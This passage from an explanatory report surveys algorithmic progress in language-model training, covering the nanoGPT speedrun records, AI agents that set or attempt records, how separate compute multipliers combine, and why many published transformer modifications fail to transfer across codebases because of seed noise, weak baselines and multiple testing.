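Researchers also use the speedrun to test how well AI agents can do AI research. Josifoski, Foster and colleagues (2025) turned early records into 19 tasks for *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In each task, an agent receives the code of one record and tries to reproduce the speedup of the next. Some versions include hints, from pseudocode to a paper-style description. Across 6,840 runs, even the best agents of the time recovered less than half of the human speedup.

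Agents then began to set records themselves. METR lists four between late 2025 and early 2026, each credited to an agent together with a person:

- Hiverge improved the communication between chips and the gates on skip connections.
- Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel.
- Aster improved how kernels access memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and used shorter sequences early in training.

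According to Brunborg's list, these records cut the training time by 0.5 to 1.3 percent each and by about 4 percent together, roughly in line with other records of the period. Station also found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but notes that recent human records were not very different. METR also does not know how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

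The largest published search took place on a separate optimizer track, where contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The model and data are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimizer, schedules, initial weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex worked on the problem for two weeks in May 2026. They used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 training runs. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, a gain of 1.02×.

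The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they took their main ideas from people. After the team restarted Claude, it found the Contra-Muon optimizer in a human contestant's submission and used it in its final recipe. When the team required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Both agents made mistakes that can distort comparisons of optimizers. They sometimes tested a new method without retuning the learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down.

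A second test, in August 2026, gave the models no internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of up to eight days each, using 18 models. Every run started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726, a 1.21× gain, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 2,920. The best human submission had a claimed result of 2,600 steps, or 1.27×.

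Most models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The better ones stood out by repeating borderline results with several seeds, retesting old failures after the recipe had changed, and removing components that had stopped helping. In one experiment, Kimi K3 found coefficients that make the Newton–Schulz iteration almost exact, but the final loss was 0.002 higher. That difference is close to the noise between runs, and the result agrees with earlier evidence that Muon gains little from greater precision.

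Agents also made progress on the main track. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a 1.03× speedup. Brunborg's list has no 77.5-second entry and goes from 79.2 to 76.3 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports a larger gain for the same system on nanochat, a 1.3× speedup to reach the same loss.

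### Limits of the record list

The list contains only successes. The students ran dozens of failed experiments with optimizers, activation functions and schedules before saving 0.6 seconds. The May test with AI agents used 14,000 chip-hours to save 60 steps in a run that takes minutes. The multipliers therefore don't count the compute spent finding each innovation.

Noise makes the smallest factors unreliable. In its August test, Prime Intellect accepted a result only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859, about 0.0014 under the target, to keep the chance of a lucky pass to about one in a thousand. This margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. With the exponent and floor that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern transformer, it corresponds to about 1 percent of compute. Many recent records improve the time by no more than that, so the significance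 test can't confirm that each small change saved exactly the amount listed, only that a run reaches the target.

Some changes lower the measured loss without improving the training. During validation, two records lengthened the attention windows, which gives the finished model more context for its predictions, and another ruled out impossible continuations. Other changes suit the particular hardware. Training was noticeably slower when the model had 56 or 72 of the small learned numbers that weight its connections than when it had 64, probably because of how eight chips divide them.

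Some settings also work better because the training run is short. The model trains on 0.73 billion tokens, or about 6 per parameter, which is less than a third of the Chinchilla-optimal amount. One January 2025 record decayed the learning rate to 10 percent of its peak instead of to zero. Bergsma and colleagues found that this helps in very short runs but hurts in longer ones, so a developer of a large model would be wrong to copy it.

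Jordan acknowledges that some of the techniques are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the output scores. But most of the speedup achieved by October 2024 carried over to a model 12 times as large, and Muon carried over to much larger models than that. The combined speedup is better evidence about larger models than the speedup from any one record.

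The order of the records also affects how much credit each change receives, because contestants measure every change against the recipe at the time. In November 2024, using separate weights for the token table and the output layer was part of the standard recipe and had just given a 1.11× speedup. About 40 records later, sharing the weights again helped save another 2.5 percent, and soon afterwards another record shared them for the first two-thirds of training and separated them for the rest. These results are consistent because the best choice depends on the rest of the recipe. Adding the same changes in a different order could give each a different multiplier, although the final training time would be the same. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, flukeskywalker rearranges the speedrun's ingredients to build stronger baselines from ordinary components.

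## How separate gains combine

Researchers often estimate total progress in training methods by multiplying the gains from individual changes. When Gundlach and colleagues tested this, the combined gain was less than half the product. In other experiments, the combined gain was much closer to the product. The gap depends partly on whether experimenters add changes to an old recipe or remove them from a new one.

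### When multipliers multiply

Gains multiply exactly if researchers measure each one on top of the last. If one change cuts the compute needed from 12 units to 6, and a second cuts it from 6 to 3, the combined gain is 2 × 2 = 4. The speedrun records combine this way.

Most published gains come from separate experiments with different baselines. Multiplying these gains together assumes that each change saves the same fraction of compute in every training recipe. That would be true if, for example, each change multiplied the reducible loss by a fixed factor and left the irreducible loss and the scaling exponent unchanged.

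Scale-dependent gains need more care, because the first change lowers the compute at which the second one operates. If A has the gain function f_A, and B has f_B when added to a recipe that already includes A, the combined gain is

f(C) = f_A(C) · f_B(C/f_A(C)).

Suppose A saves 10× at 10^22 FLOPs and B's gain grows with compute as C^0.28, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM does. The total should use B's gain at 10^21 FLOPs, the compute that remains after A's saving. Using B's gain at 10^22 would overstate the total by a factor of 1.9.

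### Four components removed together

The table collects the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured by replacing one component of their small transformer at a time.

| Component | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding | Sinusoidal | RoPE | 1.44× |
| Position of normalization | Post-norm | Pre-norm | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | Layer normalization | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
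| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain in both comparisons. Between the rolled-back transformer, which uses the old version of each changed component, and the modern one, the product of the gains is 3.55×, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain 7.9×.

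The second result adds little evidence about whether separate gains multiply, because nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same few components. For the step from the LSTM to the rolled-back transformer, the predicted gain was 6.1× (21.7 ÷ 3.55), close to the measured 5.9× (7.9 ÷ 1.33).

The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. The separate gains come from individual training runs, while the combined gains of 1.33× and 7.9× come from fitted curves. Individual runs would give combined gains of 2.7× and 5.9×. Using 2.7× in place of 1.33×, the product of the separate gains is too high by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2.7. The comparison also requires extending the fitted curves slightly, because they start at 10^16 FLOPs and the transformers reach the target loss of 5.3 at about 10^15.

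### Adding changes and removing them

Two changes can overlap by fixing the same problem. For example, pre-norm and a long warmup both protect a transformer from large early gradients, so adding one helps less if the model already has the other. Changes can also complement each other, with each working best when the other is present. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. They also note that Adam helps transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

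These two kinds of interaction have opposite effects on the product. The table shows invented compute requirements for reaching the same loss.

| Recipe | Overlapping changes | Complementary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 12 | 12 |
| With A only | 8 | 10 |
| With B only | 6 | 8 |
| With both | 5 | 5 |
| Combined gain | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| Product when adding each to the old recipe | 3.0× | 1.8× |
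| Product when removing each from the new recipe | 1.9× | 3.2× |

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a modern recipe and found that the product of the separate gains was higher than the combined gain. Complementary changes produce this pattern, whereas overlap would have made the product too low. The Model T comparison therefore fits their result and implies that the modern components work better together.

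However, the 1.33× figure implies implausibly strong interactions. If components interact only in pairs, the product of the gains from adding each one separately to the old recipe equals the square of the combined gain divided by the product of the gains measured by removing each one separately. This gives 1.33²/3.55, or 0.5×, so the modern components added separately would on balance have doubled the compute needed. With the 2.7× figure, the same calculation gives a more plausible 2.1×.

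Unequal tuning could explain part of the discrepancy. The researchers tried as few as three learning rates for each separate replacement, but they tuned the complete rolled-back transformer much more thoroughly. An old component that needed an unusual learning rate would look worse when swapped in alone than as part of the complete rollback.

### How order affects credit

Interactions also make the credit for each change depend on the order in which developers adopt the changes. In the overlapping example, the combined gain is 2.4× in either order, but the individual gains differ. If developers adopt A first, A gives a 1.5× gain and B then gives 1.6×. If they adopt B first, B gives 2× and A then gives 1.2×.

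One solution is to average each innovation's gain over all possible orders, and economists call the result its Shapley value. For multipliers, the average has to be geometric. A gets √(1.5 × 1.2) = 1.34× and B gets √(2 × 1.6) = 1.79×, and these multiply to 2.4×. The averages divide the credit consistently, but a developer who adds A to a recipe that already includes B would still gain 1.2×, not 1.34×.

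The method also requires many experiments. Four changes can be adopted in 24 orders and combined into 16 recipes. Gundlach and colleagues tested only the two complete recipes and versions of the modern one with a single change undone. Ho and colleagues avoided extra training by applying Shapley values to the predictions of their fitted formula. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to greater compute and the rest to better algorithms.

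### Recipes tested both ways

Sanderson and colleagues added layer normalization, RoPE and FlashAttention to a small GPT-2-style model, first separately and then together.

| Model | Layer normalization | RoPE | FlashAttention | Product | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 1.84× | 1.87× | 1.06× | 3.65× | 3.48× |
| Larger | 1.42× | 1.35× | 1.00× | 1.92× | 1.80× |

The combined gains are only 5 to 6 percent below the products of the separate gains, which is within the noise suggested by FlashAttention's impossible 1.06×. But in the larger model, the combination lowered the loss by 0.255, more than the 0.198 total from the separate changes (0.044, 0.144 and 0.010). The multipliers don't reflect this because they measure only the time needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

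Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, ran a more systematic test on a model with about 51 million active parameters, trained on 300 million tokens. There were five possible changes:

- mixture-of-experts layers
- the Muon optimizer
- Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, in place of six of the eight attention layers
- extra normalization of each layer's output
- a learned gate on the output of attention, with a narrower MLP to keep the number of active parameters similar

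Testing every combination would have taken 32 recipes, so Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16, each with two seeds. Comparing the average loss of the recipes with and without a change shows its effect across many combinations of the other changes.

Mixture-of-experts lowered the average loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, Gated DeltaNet by 0.037 and extra normalization by 0.019. Using the exponent and floor that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, these reductions correspond to compute savings of roughly 1.7×, 1.3×, 1.2× and 1.1×. The reductions were mostly additive. In the strongest interactions, one change altered another's benefit by about 0.024, equivalent to about 15 percent of compute. Some of these interactions increased the gains and others reduced them, so they largely cancelled out.

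The gate's measured benefit depended on the baseline. Adding it alone to the plain model lowered the loss by 0.019, a gain of about 1.1×, but it had no detectable benefit on average across the 16 combinations. The experiment doesn't show which of the other changes made the gate redundant, because its design can't separate the interaction between any two changes from the interaction among the other three. Sengupta also used one learning rate for all the AdamW recipes and one for all the Muon recipes, so some interactions may reflect tuning.

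*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open language model from a group of Swiss institutions, reports separate tests of several changes at larger scale, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The baseline's training loss was 2.037. The AdEMAMix optimizer lowered it to 2.002, and a new activation function, xIELU, lowered it to 1.997. xIELU uses a squared curve for positive inputs, as ReLU² does, but also responds to negative ones. A warmup-stable-decay schedule with a lower peak learning rate gave 2.033, and preventing attention between unrelated documents made no difference.

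The team then combined these changes in a model with 3 billion parameters, adding QK-norm and a training objective that skips 2 percent of tokens to discourage memorization. The loss fell from 1.906 to 1.843, and the new recipe matched the baseline's final loss with 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens, a gain of 1.4× to 1.7×. The reduction of 0.063 is somewhat smaller than the 0.079 total for the separate changes. But the same compute saving lowers the loss by less in a larger model, and the combined recipe included two extra changes, so this isn't a clean test of whether the gains multiply.

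Hernández-Cano and colleagues also trained their recipe on the same text used in OLMo 2's first 20,000 training steps. It matched OLMo 2's loss with 46 percent fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30 percent fewer at 7 billion, which are gains of 1.9× and 1.4×. The larger Apertus model's loss jumped several times because the learning rate was too high for AdEMAMix, so better tuning might raise the 1.4× gain. Both comparisons stop partway through a planned run, so the ranking of the two recipes could still change.

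### Rebuilding the total to 2023

The gains measured in small experiments account for only a small part of the progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the combined gain from their experiments, 7.9×, by other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts (2×), better data (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×). The result was about 76×, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Even 76× is correct only if the last three gains multiply fully.

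Extending the scaling curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a much larger total:

| Source of gain | Multiplier | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including experts | about 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The first two gains depend on scale and together make up 88 percent. In a summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, put that share at 91 percent for the larger compute budgets of 2025. The last factor is roughly the 1.33× from the joint test times 2× for experts. Using the separate gains of 3.55× instead would raise the total to about 9,000×.

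The 3.7× for rebalancing is probably too high, but correcting it would hardly change the total. The researchers measured the gain from the LSTM to a well-balanced 2017-style transformer, about 1,300×, and used the rebalancing formula to divide it into two steps. A smaller gain from rebalancing would therefore mean a larger gain from the other step.

The choice of compute level matters far more. If the transformer uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the published curves give a gain of about 1,400× for this transition, close to the reported figure. If the LSTM uses that amount instead, they give only about 230×, and the total gain falls to around 600×.

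### The remaining gap

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, but the uncertainty in both figures is larger than that gap. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation, and they didn't observe a gain of even 10,000× in their data. The figure assumes that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 7.8 months. Halving every 9.6 months, which is within their main model's 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, would give 3,360× over the same period. Parker Whitfill has argued that selection bias may have inflated the estimate by about a factor of ten, which would be enough to explain the whole gap.

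If the gap is real, better training data is the most likely explanation. Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better algorithms, while the 3,360× figure excludes data and tokenizers. Multiplying it by 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers gives about 17,000×. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also attributes much of the measured progress to data, partly because developers now train models on text written by other models, but it questions whether the numbers add up.

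Forethought's objection to the 2× for experts explains little of a gap that ends in 2023, because it applies mainly to later, sparser models.

### Progress against different baselines

Even a correct total doesn't determine a rate of progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with a growing budget. The gain over an LSTM rises by 63 percent a year, from 1,000× to about 4,300× after three years, while the gain over a dense transformer stays at 2×.

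The 0 percent figure depends on experts saving 2× at every scale. If their advantage grows with compute, as some studies suggest, there would be some growth against dense transformers too.

Forecasters who extend past rates of algorithmic progress therefore need to know which baseline those rates were measured against. The 63 percent rate would continue only while training budgets kept growing, because at a constant budget this developer's gain over the LSTM would stay constant.

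## Why many proposed improvements do not transfer

Most of the multipliers in the earlier sections come from the people who developed the innovation. When other researchers test the same change in their own code, the gain often shrinks or vanishes. Large comparisons in 2021 and 2026 found that most proposed changes to the transformer do not transfer, meaning they fail to help in another codebase, on another task or at another model size. Some of these changes probably never helped, while others may have failed because the test did not suit them.

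### More than 40 changes in one codebase

The standard reference on this problem is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, a 2021 Google study by Narang, Fedus and colleagues. Their baseline was a 223-million-parameter encoder–decoder transformer, in which one stack of blocks processes the input and another generates the output. They reimplemented more than 40 published modifications, in 51 variants, and trained nearly all of them on 34 billion tokens with the baseline's hyperparameters. They further trained each model on three language tasks, and separately trained every design to translate English into German.

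Only 15 of the 51 variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and only eight lowered it by more than 0.02. Five of those eight used gated activation functions, which multiply one projection of the input by another. The best of the five, SwiGLU, reached 1.789. The other three, two mixture-of-experts models and one model with a large searchable memory, had two to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

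Narang and colleagues found that the helpful changes tended to be small, such as a new activation function or RMSNorm, or to add parameters or make the model slower. Mixture of softmaxes, for example, lowered the loss by 0.017 but cut training speed by 36 percent. Several other helpful changes, including the expert layers, came from the same codebase the team used for its tests. This suggests a gain can depend on details of the code, since developers choose settings that suit both their method and the codebase. Programming mistakes are a less likely explanation for the failures. The team asked the creators of 12 techniques to check its implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

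To see how much tuning could help, the team tuned the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly instead of using a different one at each depth. With the standard settings, its loss was 2.40 after an eighth of the full run, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Only two of 25 further configurations did better, and both used a slightly larger model with 2 repetitions instead of 16. The best loss was 2.265, which closed about 60 percent of the gap to the baseline, but with so few repetitions the model had lost most of what made the design distinctive.

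Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if unsuitable settings were the main problem, more of the methods would have worked well by chance. This reasoning is weaker for methods whose best settings differ systematically from the baseline's, as Muon's do. But SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which did well in their test, are now standard in language models.

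### Weak baselines

Retuning an old method can erase the apparent progress of several new ones. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network and a cell that Google had found by automated search. They tuned all three with a program that tries many combinations of hyperparameters and learns which ones look promising. The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

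| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After the new tuning, the LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimate the noise between runs at about 0.4 and treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead is probably real. It also won clearly on a second word-level dataset, though the three designs were nearly tied at predicting single characters. The recurrent highway network gained least from the new tuning, probably because its developers had already tuned it well. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned ordinary LSTM beats more complex designs.

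A baseline can also look weak if the experimenter measures it before its run finishes. Suppose a researcher plans to train two recipes for 100,000 steps each, and the new one takes 80 hours while the old one takes 100. Comparing them after 80 hours exaggerates the gain, because the old recipe would have reached a lower loss in a run planned for 80 hours. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in the original papers for four of the six methods it tested.

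"No Train No Gain" tested six methods for making training more efficient. Two train only some of the layers at a time, two select the most useful training examples, and two are the optimizers Lion and Sophia. Each method had a fixed budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics processor, and the learning-rate decay finished exactly when the budget ran out. To compare results from different machines, the paper measured training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time one step takes on a reference machine.

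With 24 hours of training, none of the six methods reliably improved the language-task scores of BERT or T5 models. The multiplier for layer stacking, which trains a shallow model, copies its layers to double the depth, and continues training, depended strongly on the budget. A T5 model trained this way for 6 hours scored 38.9 on a test of following instructions. The baseline needed more than 12 hours to match that score, so the multiplier was over 2×. With 24 hours, stacking still scored 38.9 while the baseline scored 39.5, so the multiplier was below 1×.

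Sophia showed no speedup even when Kaddour and colleagues left out the time it spends estimating curvature. Its claimed 2× gain also disappeared in the later optimizer comparisons. However, a day on one processor is a small budget, and the team acknowledges that its results may not hold for much longer runs.

Even in much larger models, differences in tuning can have a larger effect than an innovation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained an ordinary Llama-style transformer with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 2.5 points higher across ten benchmarks than Nvidia's model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from the same data. The new design Allen-Zhu was testing added only 0.8 points to a similar average.

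### The Tencent study

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the 2021 experiment with newer ideas and larger models. Their baseline was a Llama-style transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, which already included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and RoPE. They trained it and 19 modified versions on 23 billion tokens each, about 19 per parameter, with the same optimizer settings. No modification changed the FLOPs per step by more than 0.13 percent. They compared the models mainly by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rather than by loss.

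The team trained the baseline with three seeds to measure the noise floor, the variation without any change to the recipe. The three averages were 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The table shows how far each modification was from the baseline's mean. It also gives results for the 12 modifications the team tried at 3 billion parameters.

| Modification | What it does | Change at 1.2B, points | In standard deviations | Change at 3B, points |
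|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Uses post-norm for the MLP | +0.7 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich normalization | Also normalizes layer outputs | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Squares positive activations | +0.5 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Selective attention | Lets some heads mask tokens for others | +0.4 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
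| QK-norm and GeGLU | Adds a different gated activation | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Gated attention and QK-norm | Adds a gate to attention's output | +0.3 | +1.2 | not tested |
| Softmax cap | Limits match scores to ±50 | +0.2 | +1.2 | not tested |
| Selective attention and QK-norm | Combines the two | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Value residual | Reuses the first layer's values | +0.2 | +0.8 | not tested |
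| GeGLU | Replaces SwiGLU | 0.0 | +0.2 | not tested |
| DenseFormer | Averages earlier layers' outputs | −0.2 | −1.0 | not tested |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of weights from another | −0.5 | −2.5 | not tested |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.9 | −4.4 | not tested |
| Hyper-connections, simplified | Adds a second residual stream | −2.0 | −9.8 | diverged |
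| Attention Residuals | Applies attention over earlier layers | −6.1 | −29.5 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Sharpens attention by a learned factor | −6.2 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces the softmax | −16.1 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

Six modifications were more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six were more than two below it, and seven were in between. After correcting for the number of tests, Zhao and colleagues found only two significant improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. HybridNorm diverged at 3 billion parameters, so Softpick was the only significant improvement that also trained at that size.

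### Seed noise and multiple testing

Seed noise can easily look like progress. In these models, match scores almost never reach the limit that the softmax cap imposes, so the capped version is practically the same as the baseline, yet it scored 0.25 points above the baseline's mean. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes a more misleading case, in which one design with 123 million parameters beat another at 30 checkpoints. The checkpoints all came from a single pair of runs with the same seed, so they amounted to one comparison. Runs with more seeds showed that the shared seed was among the best for the winner and among the worst for the loser.

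Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation between training runs. When Melis and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed, the results varied almost as much as with different seeds, because the processor did not always add numbers in the same order.

Testing many ideas makes a lucky result more likely. If 19 changes have no effect and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a significance test by luck, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one passes. With the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured, the best of 19 useless changes would on average appear to gain about 0.4 points, nearly as much as QK-norm did. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

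However, their calculation treats the standard deviation as known, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it. A comparison of one new run with three baseline runs should allow for this:

t = Δ / (s · √(1 + 1/3))

p = 1 − t/√(t² + 2)

Here Δ is the difference from the baseline's mean, s is the standard deviation, and p is the probability that noise alone would produce a difference at least that large in either direction. For HybridNorm, t is 2.8 and p is 0.11, which is not significant even before the correction. For Softpick, the team ran three seeds, and its own comparison of the two sets of runs gives p = 0.0053. The correction multiplies this by 19, which gives 0.10, so Softpick's difference is not significant either.

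Softpick passes if all recipes are assumed to be equally noisy. The team also ran three seeds of QK-norm. Pooling the three noise estimates gives a corrected p of about 0.01 for Softpick and 0.24 for HybridNorm. The evidence at 1.2 billion parameters therefore supports at most one improvement. The three largest failures remain significant under both calculations.

The true noise may also be larger than the estimate. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that each seed changed the order of the training data and in another that the order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed, their estimate leaves out the variation caused by data order.

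A correction for multiple comparisons can only account for tests that researchers report. If a developer tries 20 ideas and publishes only the best one, readers who don't know about the other 19 cannot adjust for them.

### Loss and downstream scores

Most compute multipliers are based on loss, so they assume that models with the same loss are about equally capable. Tests on downstream tasks show this is only roughly true. In the 2021 study, models with lower loss usually did better, with rank correlations of 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarization and 0.69 for answering questions from memory.

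Some designs departed far from this pattern. A variant called transparent attention had a loss only 2 percent higher than the baseline's, but it scored 54.3 on the language-understanding tests, compared with the baseline's 71.7, and did slightly better than the baseline on translation. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, beat the baseline on language understanding but scored only 10.8 on summarization, compared with the baseline's 17.8.

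The gap between loss and benchmark scores was even larger in the Tencent study. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the benchmark average from 48.3 to 32.2 percent. SSMax and Attention Residuals both averaged about 42 percent, although SSMax raised the loss by 3 percent and Attention Residuals by 13 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid attention and SSMax make it harder for a model to concentrate on one token. Sigmoid attention lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 42 percent to nearly zero.

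The gap may not be this large. The team reports that sigmoid attention lowered the other 11 scores by 3 to 8 points each. With the drop on LAMBADA included, the average would fall by at most 11 points, less than the reported 16. The drops listed for SSMax are also too small to explain its average. A score of 32.2 percent is close to chance on these tests, which is surprising for a model with a nearly normal loss.

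The length of the test questions could explain the discrepancy between loss and scores. The team's version of sigmoid attention gives token s the weight

w_ts = sigmoid(q_t·k_s / √m + b) / n,

where b is a learned number and n is the length of the sequence. SSMax multiplies the match scores by a learned number times ln n. The team trained the models and measured their loss on sequences of 1,024 tokens, but many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the testing software set n to the actual length, a 100-token question would make the output of sigmoid attention about ten times as large as in training. SSMax's match scores would shrink by about a third. Measuring the loss on short texts would show whether this happened.

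Allen-Zhu's experiments provide stronger evidence that standard tests can miss a weakness. They include several linear models, which replace attention with a recurrent memory whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, most of these models matched or beat ordinary transformers in average score on 13 standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then asked each model for a birth year that the text had stated earlier. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers answered correctly at least 99.5 percent of the time and linear models 72 to 98 percent. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73 percent. A multiplier based on the standard benchmarks would therefore overstate the savings for a developer whose model must look things up in documents.

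Loss is still more sensitive than a benchmark average, but some changes in loss may have nothing to do with the innovation. Zhao and colleagues repeated their baseline on Nvidia A100 chips with nominally the same recipe. The benchmark average changed by only 0.01 points, while the loss changed by 0.015. By the rough conversions used earlier, that change in loss is equivalent to 10 to 30 percent of compute, as much as the claimed gain from many single innovations.

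### One recipe for every method

Zhao and colleagues trained every method with the same recipe, because tuning only the new methods would have given those methods an unfair advantage. The results therefore apply only to that recipe, which may be far from the best one even for the baseline. Its peak learning rate was 0.0003. For an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, Allen-Zhu searched a wide range and chose 0.002 and 0.003, about 7 to 10 times as high. The data and batch sizes differed, so the best rate for Zhao's models may be lower than Allen-Zhu's, but Zhao's baseline was probably undertuned. With a better learning rate, some of the gains might disappear and some of the rejected methods might work.

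Tuning all the methods equally would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Each 1.2-billion-parameter run took about 16 hours on eight chips. Training all 20 versions at three learning rates with three seeds each would take 180 runs, or about 23,000 chip-hours. That is less than the roughly 40,000 chip-hours Allen-Zhu used for a single run with 8 billion parameters.

A reimplementation may also differ from the original method. The Tencent versions of Attention Residuals and hyper-connections both departed from the published designs, which weakens the evidence against them. Even Softpick, the study's one success, is not the published method. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed it because the weights in ordinary attention must sum to one, so heads that find nothing relevant often put most of their weight on the first token. The two versions turn match scores x into weights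 in different ways:

- Published: max(e^(x_i) − 1, 0) / Σ |e^(x_j) − 1|
- Tencent: max(softmax(x)_i − 1/n, 0), where n is the number of tokens compared

For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the published formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, while the Tencent formula gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0, so the Tencent result is evidence only for Tencent's formula. Zuhri and colleagues found that the published formula almost matched ordinary attention at 340 million parameters, with a training loss 0.004 higher. At 1.8 billion parameters, the loss was 0.12 higher and scores fell on every benchmark. They had reused the settings for ordinary attention, and at the larger size about a fifth of the heads produced almost no output at the end of training.

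A gain can also shrink or disappear because the new codebase already contains something that does the same job. Allen-Zhu compared two linear models, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, which has an extra step that corrects what is already in its memory. Gated DeltaNet led by up to 1.1 benchmark points, but the difference shrank to 0.3 points or less when Allen-Zhu gave both models a simple way to mix information from neighbouring tokens.

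### Gains that small experiments miss

The Tencent results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable to new ideas than the headline suggests. All seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had been within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters. The team ran only one baseline seed at 3 billion, so an unusually weak baseline run could have inflated all seven gains. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, a weak run is unlikely to explain even the smallest gain.

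The ranking of these seven at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict their ranking at 3 billion. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the combination of QK-norm and GeGLU rose to first. The larger models trained on about 8 tokens per parameter, well below the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so longer runs might change the order again.

Allen-Zhu gives the clearest example of a gain that a small experiment missed. Canon layers replace each token's vector h_t with a mixture of that vector and the three before it:

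h′_t = h_t + w_0·h_t + w_1·h_(t−1) + w_2·h_(t−2) + w_3·h_(t−3)

Canon layers mix each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Their learned weights multiply the vectors entry by entry and add less than 0.2 percent to the model's parameters. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was generally smaller than the difference between random seeds. With at least a trillion training tokens, Canon layers helped in every comparison. Allen-Zhu trained each design at two learning rates, and in all four combinations of model size and training length, the worse of the two runs with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the better of the two runs without them.

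The table converts the tokens saved in reaching the ordinary model's final score on MMLU into compute multipliers.

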